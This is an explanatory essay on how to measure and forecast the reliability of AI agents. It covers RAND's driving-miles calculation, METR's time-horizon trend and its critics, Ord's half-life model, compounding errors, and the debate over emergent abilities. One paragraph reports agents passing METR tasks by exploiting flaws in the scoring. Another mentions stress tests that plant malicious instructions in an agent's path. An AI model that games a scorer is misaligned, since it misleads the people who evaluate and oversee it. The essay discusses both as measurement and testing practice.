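Showing that a system is reliable takes more runs beyond those needed to make it reliable. If an agent fails on a fraction f of independent runs, it completes n runs in a row with probability (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after n runs without a failure. The bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing 99.9% reliability therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and showing 99.99% takes about 30,000. If one run fails, showing 99.9% takes about 4,700 runs.

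The agent also has to be much better than the standard it is trying to meet. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it must fail no more than about once in 28,000 runs.

Ordinary benchmarks are far too small to establish high reliability. A perfect score on the 108 tasks of *OSWorld 2.0* would rule out only failure rates above about 2.7%, so it would not establish even 99% reliability. Running each task 28 times would produce about 3,000 runs, but they would not be independent, because repeated runs of one task tend to end the same way. Testers would need new tasks, and someone would have to check every result.

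*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, calculated what this means for cars. It used the rates of death, injury and crashes among American drivers in 2013. The figures below are at 95% confidence.

| What the test must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
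|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if the cars never fail | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before the public began to use them.

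Waymo's 271 million driverless miles now exceed every requirement in the table for injuries and crashes. For deaths, they fall just short of the smallest requirement, which applies only to a fleet with no fatal crashes. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo has reported, driving 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years. Waymo collected most of its driverless miles while already carrying passengers, which supports the conclusion that this kind of proof comes after release.

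Some researchers think the RAND calculation addresses the wrong problem because it ignores all evidence except miles driven. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, one researcher argues that nobody would develop a car without first taking many precautions, so driving should add to the confidence engineers already have from design reviews, simulation and component tests. Including that earlier confidence can greatly reduce the miles needed, but the result depends on whether the confidence was justified. The researcher still considers the RAND approach a useful check on overoptimism, since people continue to claim great safety on very little evidence.

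Fixing an agent also changes it, and Pan and colleagues note that evidence about an AI system expires when its model, tools or reference documents change. In the expense example, proving 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 claims, far fewer than the 48,000 needed to find and fix enough faults to reach it. But if engineers change the agent every week, they must either repeat the proof every week or argue that the old results still apply. Waymo has the same problem, because its mileage comes from many versions of its software.

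### Where the assumptions break down

The derivation assumed that engineers see every failure. A crash is hard to miss, but an expense agent can claim the wrong amount for months before an auditor notices. Engineers can't fix failures that nobody detects, so the effective T may be much smaller than the number of runs.

It also assumed that fixes do no harm. Pan and colleagues warn that an update can damage abilities a system already had. This matters more as the system improves. When the expense agent reaches 99.9%, a newly discovered fault typically affects only about one claim in 100,000. If the average fix breaks one other claim in 50,000, it does more harm than good, although a fix of the same quality was well worth making at 90%. The agent then stops improving until its developers get better at testing their changes.

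A fix can also remove more failures than the derivation assumes. An engineer who retrains a model on one misread receipt may correct its reading of many other layouts. Suppose each fix removes a fixed fraction q of all remaining failures. Each nine then takes about 2.3/q fixes, or 230 if q is 1%, however reliable the system already is. Karpathy's rule that every nine takes the same amount of work would then hold exactly. Failures that prompt fixes would still become rarer, so each nine would need ten times as much exposure as the last, instead of 100 times as much. With exposure doubling every six months, a nine would take about 1.7 years.

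Real systems probably fall between these cases. Language models let a developer correct many related errors at once, which is a reason to expect agents to improve faster than they would if each error needed its own patch. But Waymo's cars kept having trouble with floods after an update meant to deal with them, so a fix may not prevent even the kind of failure it targets.

Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing to find rare failures sooner. Testers inject tool faults, corrupt an agent's memory or plant malicious instructions where it will encounter them. A month of such tests can reveal problems that would take years to appear in ordinary use. However, the method works best for problems that someone has anticipated, and many rare failures are unforeseen.

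Finally, the derivation assumed that the world stays the same. When an employer redesigns its expense portal, a bank changes its login page or a government introduces a tax rule, the change can create new kinds of failure. Reliability then declines if engineers stop fixing failures, and it levels off when new kinds appear as fast as engineers can remove old ones. The standard for reliability can also change. Kalra and Paddock point out that American road deaths fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. A self-driving car only as safe as drivers were in 1994 would have had a death rate nearly 60% higher than that of drivers in 2013.

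### When a design reaches its ceiling

Even perfect detection and a stable world do not guarantee further progress, because some failures come from the design itself. The US Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a handbook for weapons programmes, calls the highest reliability that a given design and repair policy can reach its "growth potential". The ceiling depends on two quantities. One is the share m of the initial failure rate that comes from faults the engineers are willing and able to address. The other is the average fraction d by which a fix reduces a fault's rate, since fixes rarely eliminate a fault completely. When the engineers have found and treated every fault they can, the remaining share of the original failure rate is

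1 − m × d.

If m is 90% and d is 70%, 37% of the failures remain. Reliability has improved by less than half a nine, and further testing will not raise it unless engineers find better fixes or change the design.

The handbook says engineers may leave faults unfixed in some parts, such as bought-in components and older equipment. Many agent developers face a similar limit because they build on a model that another company trained. They can improve the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, but they cannot repair the model. Their product's reliability may level off and then improve abruptly when the supplier releases a new model. The new model may also fail in unfamiliar ways, so developers have to repeat part of their search for rare failures.

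A ceiling and a long tail can look identical on an ordinary chart, where both curves flatten, but they look different on Duane's logarithmic axes. In a long tail, the line keeps falling at the same slope. Engineers mostly find failures they have not seen before, and more exposure helps. Near a ceiling, the line bends towards the horizontal. The same failures keep returning despite attempts to fix them, and more exposure helps little.

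An early attempt at computer use shows how a design can stall. In OpenAI's first years, Karpathy worked on an agent that would operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, as part of a project called Universe. As he tells Patel, the agent had to learn by trying actions and receiving a reward when it succeeded. It began with nearly random key presses and clicks, which almost never succeeded, so it had almost no rewards to learn from. If a task needs ten correct actions in a row and a random action is correct one time in 100, only one attempt in 10^20 will succeed. More computing power could not realistically have made up for that.

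Developers got past this obstacle by building computer-use agents on language models. These models have already learned much about text and the tasks people do with it, so the agents succeed often enough for rewards to be useful even before any further training. Karpathy concludes that the project came so early that he and his colleagues should not have been working on it. His account is one participant's recollection. Because the agent never reached its first nine, the account is better evidence for limits on capability than on reliability.

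In October 2025, he suspected that agents still lacked important parts. One was continual learning, since a user could not just tell an agent something and expect it to remember. Such an agent can repeat a mistake the day after someone corrects it, and the mistake remains one of its rare failures until a developer changes the model or the harness.

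## Has the length of task that agents can finish grown smoothly?

Agents had improved at a nearly constant rate across six years of METR's results by October 2025, when Karpathy listed what they still lacked. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

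### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score. The original set had 170. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives examples of how long tasks take people. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes three seconds, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data to a new format, working out the rules only from examples, takes 56 minutes. Getting a tool that tests trading strategies to run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

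METR then times skilled professionals on the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. The original study used more than 800 of their attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

Next, each agent attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study and six in METR's current procedure. METR counts each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, it sets a pass mark that represents human performance.

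Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis. The probability of success on a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the formula gives one half, so h is the agent's 50% horizon.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* gives the original 50% horizon as 59 minutes and the 80% horizon as 15 minutes. These figures imply that β is about 1, which simplifies the formula to h/(h + t). It predicts 92% success on a five-minute task, 33% on a two-hour task and 11% on an eight-hour task. With the same β, success on a job of fixed length rises from 20% to 80% while the horizon grows 16-fold, and the people who do that job may experience this as sudden automation.

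The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's page of time-horizon measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon does not mean even odds on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and gave mixed results on the rest.

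The people METR times are also new to the task, as a recent hire or freelance contractor would be. On real issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers to make the fixes. A task that takes a newcomer two hours may therefore take someone who knows the project 7 to 24 minutes.

### The readings from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from that release, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

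| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
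| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The January estimates are therefore slightly too high compared with the one for Opus 4.6.

Several doubling times are in circulation because analysts start the trend at different dates and use different versions of the task set.

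| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 207 days (166 to 240) | 3.4-fold |
| 2019 to 2025, old and new tasks combined | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7-fold |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Later readings in 2026 | about 4 months | 8-fold |

The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic are among those who estimated a doubling time of about four months. Starting from five hours at the end of 2025, the forecast for a year later would be about 18 hours at the long-run rate, 40 hours with a four-month doubling time, and 86 hours with an 89-day doubling time.

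In January 2026, Cotra had to choose among these rates to forecast the longest horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, and put her 80th percentile at about 40 hours. By early March, after the measurement for Opus 4.6, she thought those forecasts were much too conservative.

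### One curve, a bend or noise?

On a logarithmic chart, METR's measurements of task length from 2019 to early 2025 lie close to a straight line, and an exponential curve fits them much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. However, when METR tested o3 in April 2025, it was already well above the line, by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.006). In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had seen a case for much faster progress in 2025, but found that progress had come without any very large jumps. Growth became faster but stayed gradual, which appears as a bend in the line.

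*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 release, dates the change to 2024, when growth rose from about threefold a year to about tenfold. It attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for successful attempts, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. By then, reinforcement learning would take up a large enough share of developers' computing budgets that spending on it could no longer grow much faster than the budgets themselves.

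Part of the bend comes from METR's choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with the old set of tasks and 89 days with the new one. The estimated task lengths for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line steeper for the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

The time a task takes a human may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for agents. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's results for 26 models without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. They found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to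 five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models progressed through most of that easier range in 2024, so some of the apparent acceleration may have required no unusual progress.

The easy stretch cannot explain all of the acceleration, because growth stayed fast afterwards. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, had a horizon of about 40 minutes, and 14 months later Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. That is 4.2 doublings, or one every 102 days. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was at the bottom of its interval, the doubling time was still about 143 days, well below the long-run figure of nearly seven months. This calculation treats the o1 reading as exact and uses only two models, but it is evidence that the acceleration was real.

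It is harder to tell whether Opus 4.6 itself was a step. It came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, four months or 89 days, it would have grown to about 6.4, 7.7 or 9 hours by then. The estimate for Opus 4.6, 12 hours, is higher than all three, but its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours includes them all.

The trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate because many of the errors affect all models alike. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by allowing for uncertainty in the human times. No variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical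 difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

One possible error does affect the slope. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and growth has been faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this and asked METR for it.

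### What Epoch's index adds

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines models' scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

Epoch found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The pace has hardly changed since. Epoch's later estimate for the period from September 2024 is 14 points a year, and the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year.

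The two measures agree surprisingly well. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, Epoch's index rose by about 24 points and METR's horizon doubled about six times, which is roughly four points per doubling. At that rate, the index's pace since April 2024 is equivalent to a doubling about every 100 days, compared with about every 190 days before. The conversion is crude because it is based on only two models, but the match suggests that the 2024 acceleration is not peculiar to METR's tasks.

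The index rises in a straight line and the horizon rises exponentially, but both can describe the same progress. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units. Nobody knows whether one more index point, or one more doubling of the horizon, always means the same improvement, in the way that one more degree Celsius always means the same increase in heat. On this view, "improving exponentially" describes the chosen scale as much as it describes the models. The objection also applies to bends, since stretching part of a scale can create or remove one. If two scales bend at about the same time, that is some evidence that the bend reflects a real change in progress, but it doesn't fully answer the objection.

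A second bend may have begun in late 2025, at least at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and reported on 5 November 2026. Its main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's overall estimate is also a doubling of the pace, but with a range of 1.3 to 3 and only for abilities that are easy to measure. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

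The shape of Anthropic's record depends on which models an analyst includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step at Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace. He argues that adding the unreleased models rules out that reading and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9.

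The acceleration at Anthropic is compatible with Epoch's steady pace, because Epoch follows the best released model from any company. One developer can speed up without changing that pace by catching up with competitors or by keeping its newest models in-house. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's finding, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence about what caused the acceleration.

### Where the measurement runs out

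To estimate the task length at which an agent's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that point. The January 2026 set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People had timed five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few that could show where its ability ended. The top of the interval for its 50% point is about 5.5 times the estimate, compared with 2.3 times for Opus 4.5.

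METR's David Rein warned on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Timothy B. Lee quotes him in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) and concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

As the supply of unsolved tasks shrinks, technical choices matter more. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a METR research note, gives the example of a fitting mistake that METR corrected in March. The mistake was in regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes, and it had distorted the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The horizon chart therefore cannot show whether agents' progress slowed, held steady or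 accelerated past that point.

Cheating widened the uncertainty further. An agent can get a passing score without doing the task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR uses software to search for such runs, and human reviewers then decide how to score them. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were about 11 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. The lowest and highest differ by about 4.6 doublings, which is a year and a half of progress if task length doubles every four months. METR considered none of these figures robust.

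METR published a broader set of tests on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The tests include tasks that take people far longer than those in the old set, and more open-ended work, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

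Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially in the new tests, but models were weaker where the work needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show lower ability, but not necessarily slower growth. In its original study, METR rated tasks for "messiness", using 16 features such as novelty and a changing environment. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate to the less messy ones. This may not hold for the new tasks, which require a kind of judgement that the older ones mostly did not.

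### What the critics dispute

Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but rejects human time as a measure of their difficulty. One task, a payment-processing program with awkward rules about currencies and time zones, took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. A tedious task might take a person just as long, yet an agent could finish it easily. Ord accepts that human time is an imperfect guide, since agents fail at some spatial puzzles that people solve in seconds and quickly do calculations that would take people a very long time. The objection weakens any claim about what a given horizon means outside METR's set of tasks. It weakens the evidence for the trend less, because later models have kept succeeding on tasks that take people longer.

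The rate of growth varies between sets of tasks. When METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, the horizon doubled about every 70 days. On METR's own tasks, the doubling time for 2024 models was 143 days. METR suspects that the benchmark's time estimates were too low for the easier issues, which would make growth look faster than it was.

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks rarely punish mistakes, limit resources or involve other agents, and that the sample of professionals is exceedingly small and biased. METR itself lists those features of the tasks as limitations. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* accepts the chart as a record of benchmark performance but argues that it greatly overstates what agents can do in real research. For instance, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents had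 a 46% success rate on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, although that was twice the rate in March.

### Ord's half-life and higher success rates

Few employers would accept an expense agent that fails half the time, so they need to know how long a task it can complete at 80% or 99%. Toby Ord's half-life model gives a simple answer. If an agent has a constant hazard rate per minute of human time, its success falls as tasks get longer in the same way that a radioactive substance decays. The 50% horizon h is then the agent's half-life, and its success rate on a task of length t is

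2^(−t/h).

Setting this equal to a required success rate p gives a horizon of h × ln(p)/ln(0.5). For 80%, the multiplier is 0.322, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% one. This is because an agent with an 80% chance of finishing each of three equal stretches of work has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of finishing all three.

If all horizons double at the same rate, the multiplier also gives the delay before agents can do at high reliability what they now do half the time. The 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so the delay for 99% reliability is about 6.1 doubling times.

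| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Delay at a 7-month doubling | Delay at a 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 0.15 | 19 months | 11 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 3.6 years | 2 years |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 5.5 years | 3.1 years |

Beyond 99% reliability, each further nine divides the horizon by about ten. Making up that loss takes 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the faster rate. This gives the march of nines a fixed schedule, but the schedule is derived by assuming steady exponential growth, so it isn't separate evidence that the nines will arrive on time.

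METR does not publish a 99% horizon that could test the model. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and time. A few faulty tasks would also spoil the result, because even a perfect agent would score only 98% if 2% of the tasks were impossible.

The 80% horizon does allow a test of the model, which predicts 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where METR measured 15. For Opus 4.6 it predicts almost four hours, but METR's estimate was only about 1 hour 10 minutes. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about 12-fold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold. METR measured the two with different versions of the task set, and its estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. In METR's original study, by contrast, the two horizons had doubled at nearly the same rate.

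### Does the hazard fall as a task goes on?

A gap this wide between the two horizons suggests a curve that drops faster than Ord's at first and then levels off. One natural explanation is that the hazard falls during a task. An agent might be most likely to fail early, perhaps by misunderstanding the instructions, and less likely to fail once it has started correctly.

Statisticians often describe such cases with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is less than 1. In a January 2026 analysis that Zhao cites, Fergus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's results and found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Ord changed his mind about the constant hazard in February 2026.

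The value of κ matters little near the 50% horizon but a lot far from it. With κ at 0.6, an agent completes 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. But its 99% horizon is only about 1/1,160 of its 50% horizon. If horizons double every four months, agents would then reach a given task length at 99% reliability 3.4 years after reaching it at 50%, instead of two years after.

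Those forecasts depend only on the shape of the curve, whereas Zhao objects to the explanation that agents become less likely to fail as they work. To see how the curve can mislead, suppose that half of tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Within each task, the hazard is constant.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | What a constant hazard predicts from the first row |
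|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 50% | 72% | 72% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 25% | 56% | 51% |
| 4 hours | 76% | 6% | 41% | 26% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 0.4% | 29% | 7% |

The average falls more slowly than the prediction because the successes on long tasks come increasingly from the easy ones. Ord had noted this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. A declining hazard would also slow the fall. Zhao proves that falling, constant and rising hazards can all produce METR's fitted curve when its β is below 1. When β is exactly 1, only constant and rising hazards can. More data of the same kind would not help to tell these hazards apart.

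Repeated runs of the same task can help. In the example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 87% of the time if it is easy and 25% of the time if it is hard, or 56% on average. That is exactly the success rate of a single run on two-hour tasks. In Zhao's model, a single run of a task of length t succeeds with probability

exp(−Z × (t/s)^k),

where Z is the task's own difficulty and k describes the hazard within it. Two runs both succeed with probability exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k), which is the chance of one success on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. If the hazard is constant, k is 1 and the task is twice as long. If the hazard rises during a task, k is above 1 and the factor is less than two, and if it falls, the factor is more than two.

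Zhao applied this test to METR's public records of individual runs on both the original and enlarged task sets. No model's 95% interval clearly indicated a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the original data, every interval indicated a rising hazard when Zhao compared only runs that METR launched in different batches. When Zhao included all runs, the result held for all five in most versions of the analysis, but for only three on tasks that people had timed. The results were weaker on the enlarged set, where three of the five strong models that allowed a comparison between batches showed a rising hazard, but none of ten did on the tasks that people had timed.

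Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, also cited by Zhao, analyzed the same records with pass^4, which requires four successes. This made the 50% horizon 2.33 times shorter in the original data and 2.39 times shorter in the enlarged set. Zhao's model predicts that it would be four times shorter under a constant hazard. If the horizon doubles every four months, a factor of 2.39 equals about five months of progress. The reduction is modest because, on most tasks, METR's agents either always succeed or always fail.

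That consistency also makes the evidence for a rising hazard uncertain. Zhao assumes that runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is known. If several runs fail because of the same server fault, their results agree more often than those of independent runs would, and the hazard appears to rise. Comparing runs from different batches removes the effect of faults confined to one batch, but not of faults common to all batches. Errors in the human times can bias the result in the opposite direction. Zhao also assumes that long tasks have the same mix of difficulty per minute as short ones and that METR's logistic curve has the right shape.

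A further assumption is that a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a longer one. METR's data never include the same task at two lengths, so nobody can use them to check this. Without this assumption, the results could mean that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs to do it. To separate the two explanations, Zhao proposes giving agents the same task cut off at several points, running each version repeatedly and inserting errors along the way.

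## Why can gradual improvement look like a sudden step?

An agent's success rate on whole tasks can rise abruptly while its errors become steadily rarer, whether or not the hazard changes during a task. Suppose a task has 100 steps that must all go right, and the agent repairs none of its errors. The error rate in each row of this table is about a third of the rate in the row above.

| Success on one step | Errors expected in 100 steps | Success on the whole task |
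|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 97% | 3 | 4.8% |
| 99% | 1 | 36.6% |
| 99.7% | 0.3 | 74.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| 99.97% | 0.03 | 97.0% |

If time horizons double every four months, moving down one row takes six to seven months under Ord's half-life model. Someone who tried the agent at 90% and again at 97% would have seen it fail nearly every time and might have given up on it. About 13 months after the second trial, the agent would complete three tasks in four.

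Success rises fastest when the agent makes about one error per task. Whatever the task's length, going from 10% to 90% success takes about 1.3 nines of improvement in per-step reliability, or about 18 months at the same pace. On longer tasks, the rise comes later and is harder to detect by testing single steps. Success on each step has to go from 79% to 99% for a 10-step task, but only from 99.8% to 99.99% for a 1,000-step task, a change that most short tests are too small to detect.

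### How errors lead to more errors

The running-total experiment of Sinha and colleagues shows that a short test can reveal little about how a model will perform on a longer task. The researchers gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so that only execution could fail. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would have stayed above 50% until about turn 69. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although their first-step scores were nearly the same.

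Earlier errors only partly explained why accuracy fell during a run. Long inputs also did some harm, since accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the record of earlier turns was fully correct. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) largely overcame the problem with long inputs, but earlier errors still made later ones more likely. A likely reason is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of mistakes makes another mistake more probable.

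When an agent could still recover from a mistake, having that mistake in its record makes the repair less likely to succeed. This makes no difference in tasks that allow no errors, because the first mistake has already ruined the run. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing old turns from the record reduced it.

Reasoning at length before answering removed this effect and sharply increased the number of steps a model could execute in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four additions, whereas DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. At 80% success, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, per-step success rates would need to differ only between 99.81% and 99.99% to produce that 18-fold range. Adding numbers is much simpler than real agent work,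 but the researchers also found that errors led to more errors in three agent benchmarks.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about apparent steps in language models, at first in relation to model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

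People can easily mistake a plateau for a permanent limit. For example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meanings, even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters, without the architectural changes they had proposed.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring created the jumps. Suppose a model's chance of getting one token (a word or part of a word) right improves smoothly with its number of parameters N:

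p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α),

where c and α are constants and α is negative. If an answer has L tokens and all must be right, the model's score is p(N)^L. This is the formula for a task of L steps, and it produces the same late, steep rise. Counting the wrong tokens instead gives about L × (1 − p(N)), which falls smoothly.

The researchers tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, performance improved steadily instead of jumping. When they added more test questions, they found that the small models scored slightly above chance, which the original tests had been too small to show. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

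Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains, but they thought this could not be the whole explanation, because jumps also appeared in classification tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that marking a choice right or wrong also creates a sharp threshold. When they scored LaMDA by the probability it gave to each option, its jumps on these tasks disappeared.

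Later experiments found sharp changes that a smoother score did not remove. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024). On eight of 12 tests, models improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which used exam questions and mathematical word problems, they stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, the same threshold appeared on a smoother score, the probability that models gave to the correct answer. Performance then rose gradually above chance, so these results show a bend in the curve more than a jump.

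Chance in training can also produce steps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of each size that differed only in their random starting points. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that could not. As size increased, the share of successful models grew gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two clusters remained when they used a continuous score.

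Developers of the largest models cannot afford hundreds of training runs at each size. If they train only one model per size, they may see a sudden jump at a size that depends partly on luck. The experiment also had a real threshold, because successful models appeared abruptly once networks had three layers. Most models succeeded only at sizes well above that, so a developer training one model per size can first see success far above the minimum size needed.

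*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported sudden steps. Some sharp transitions also appear in continuous measures and inside models during training.

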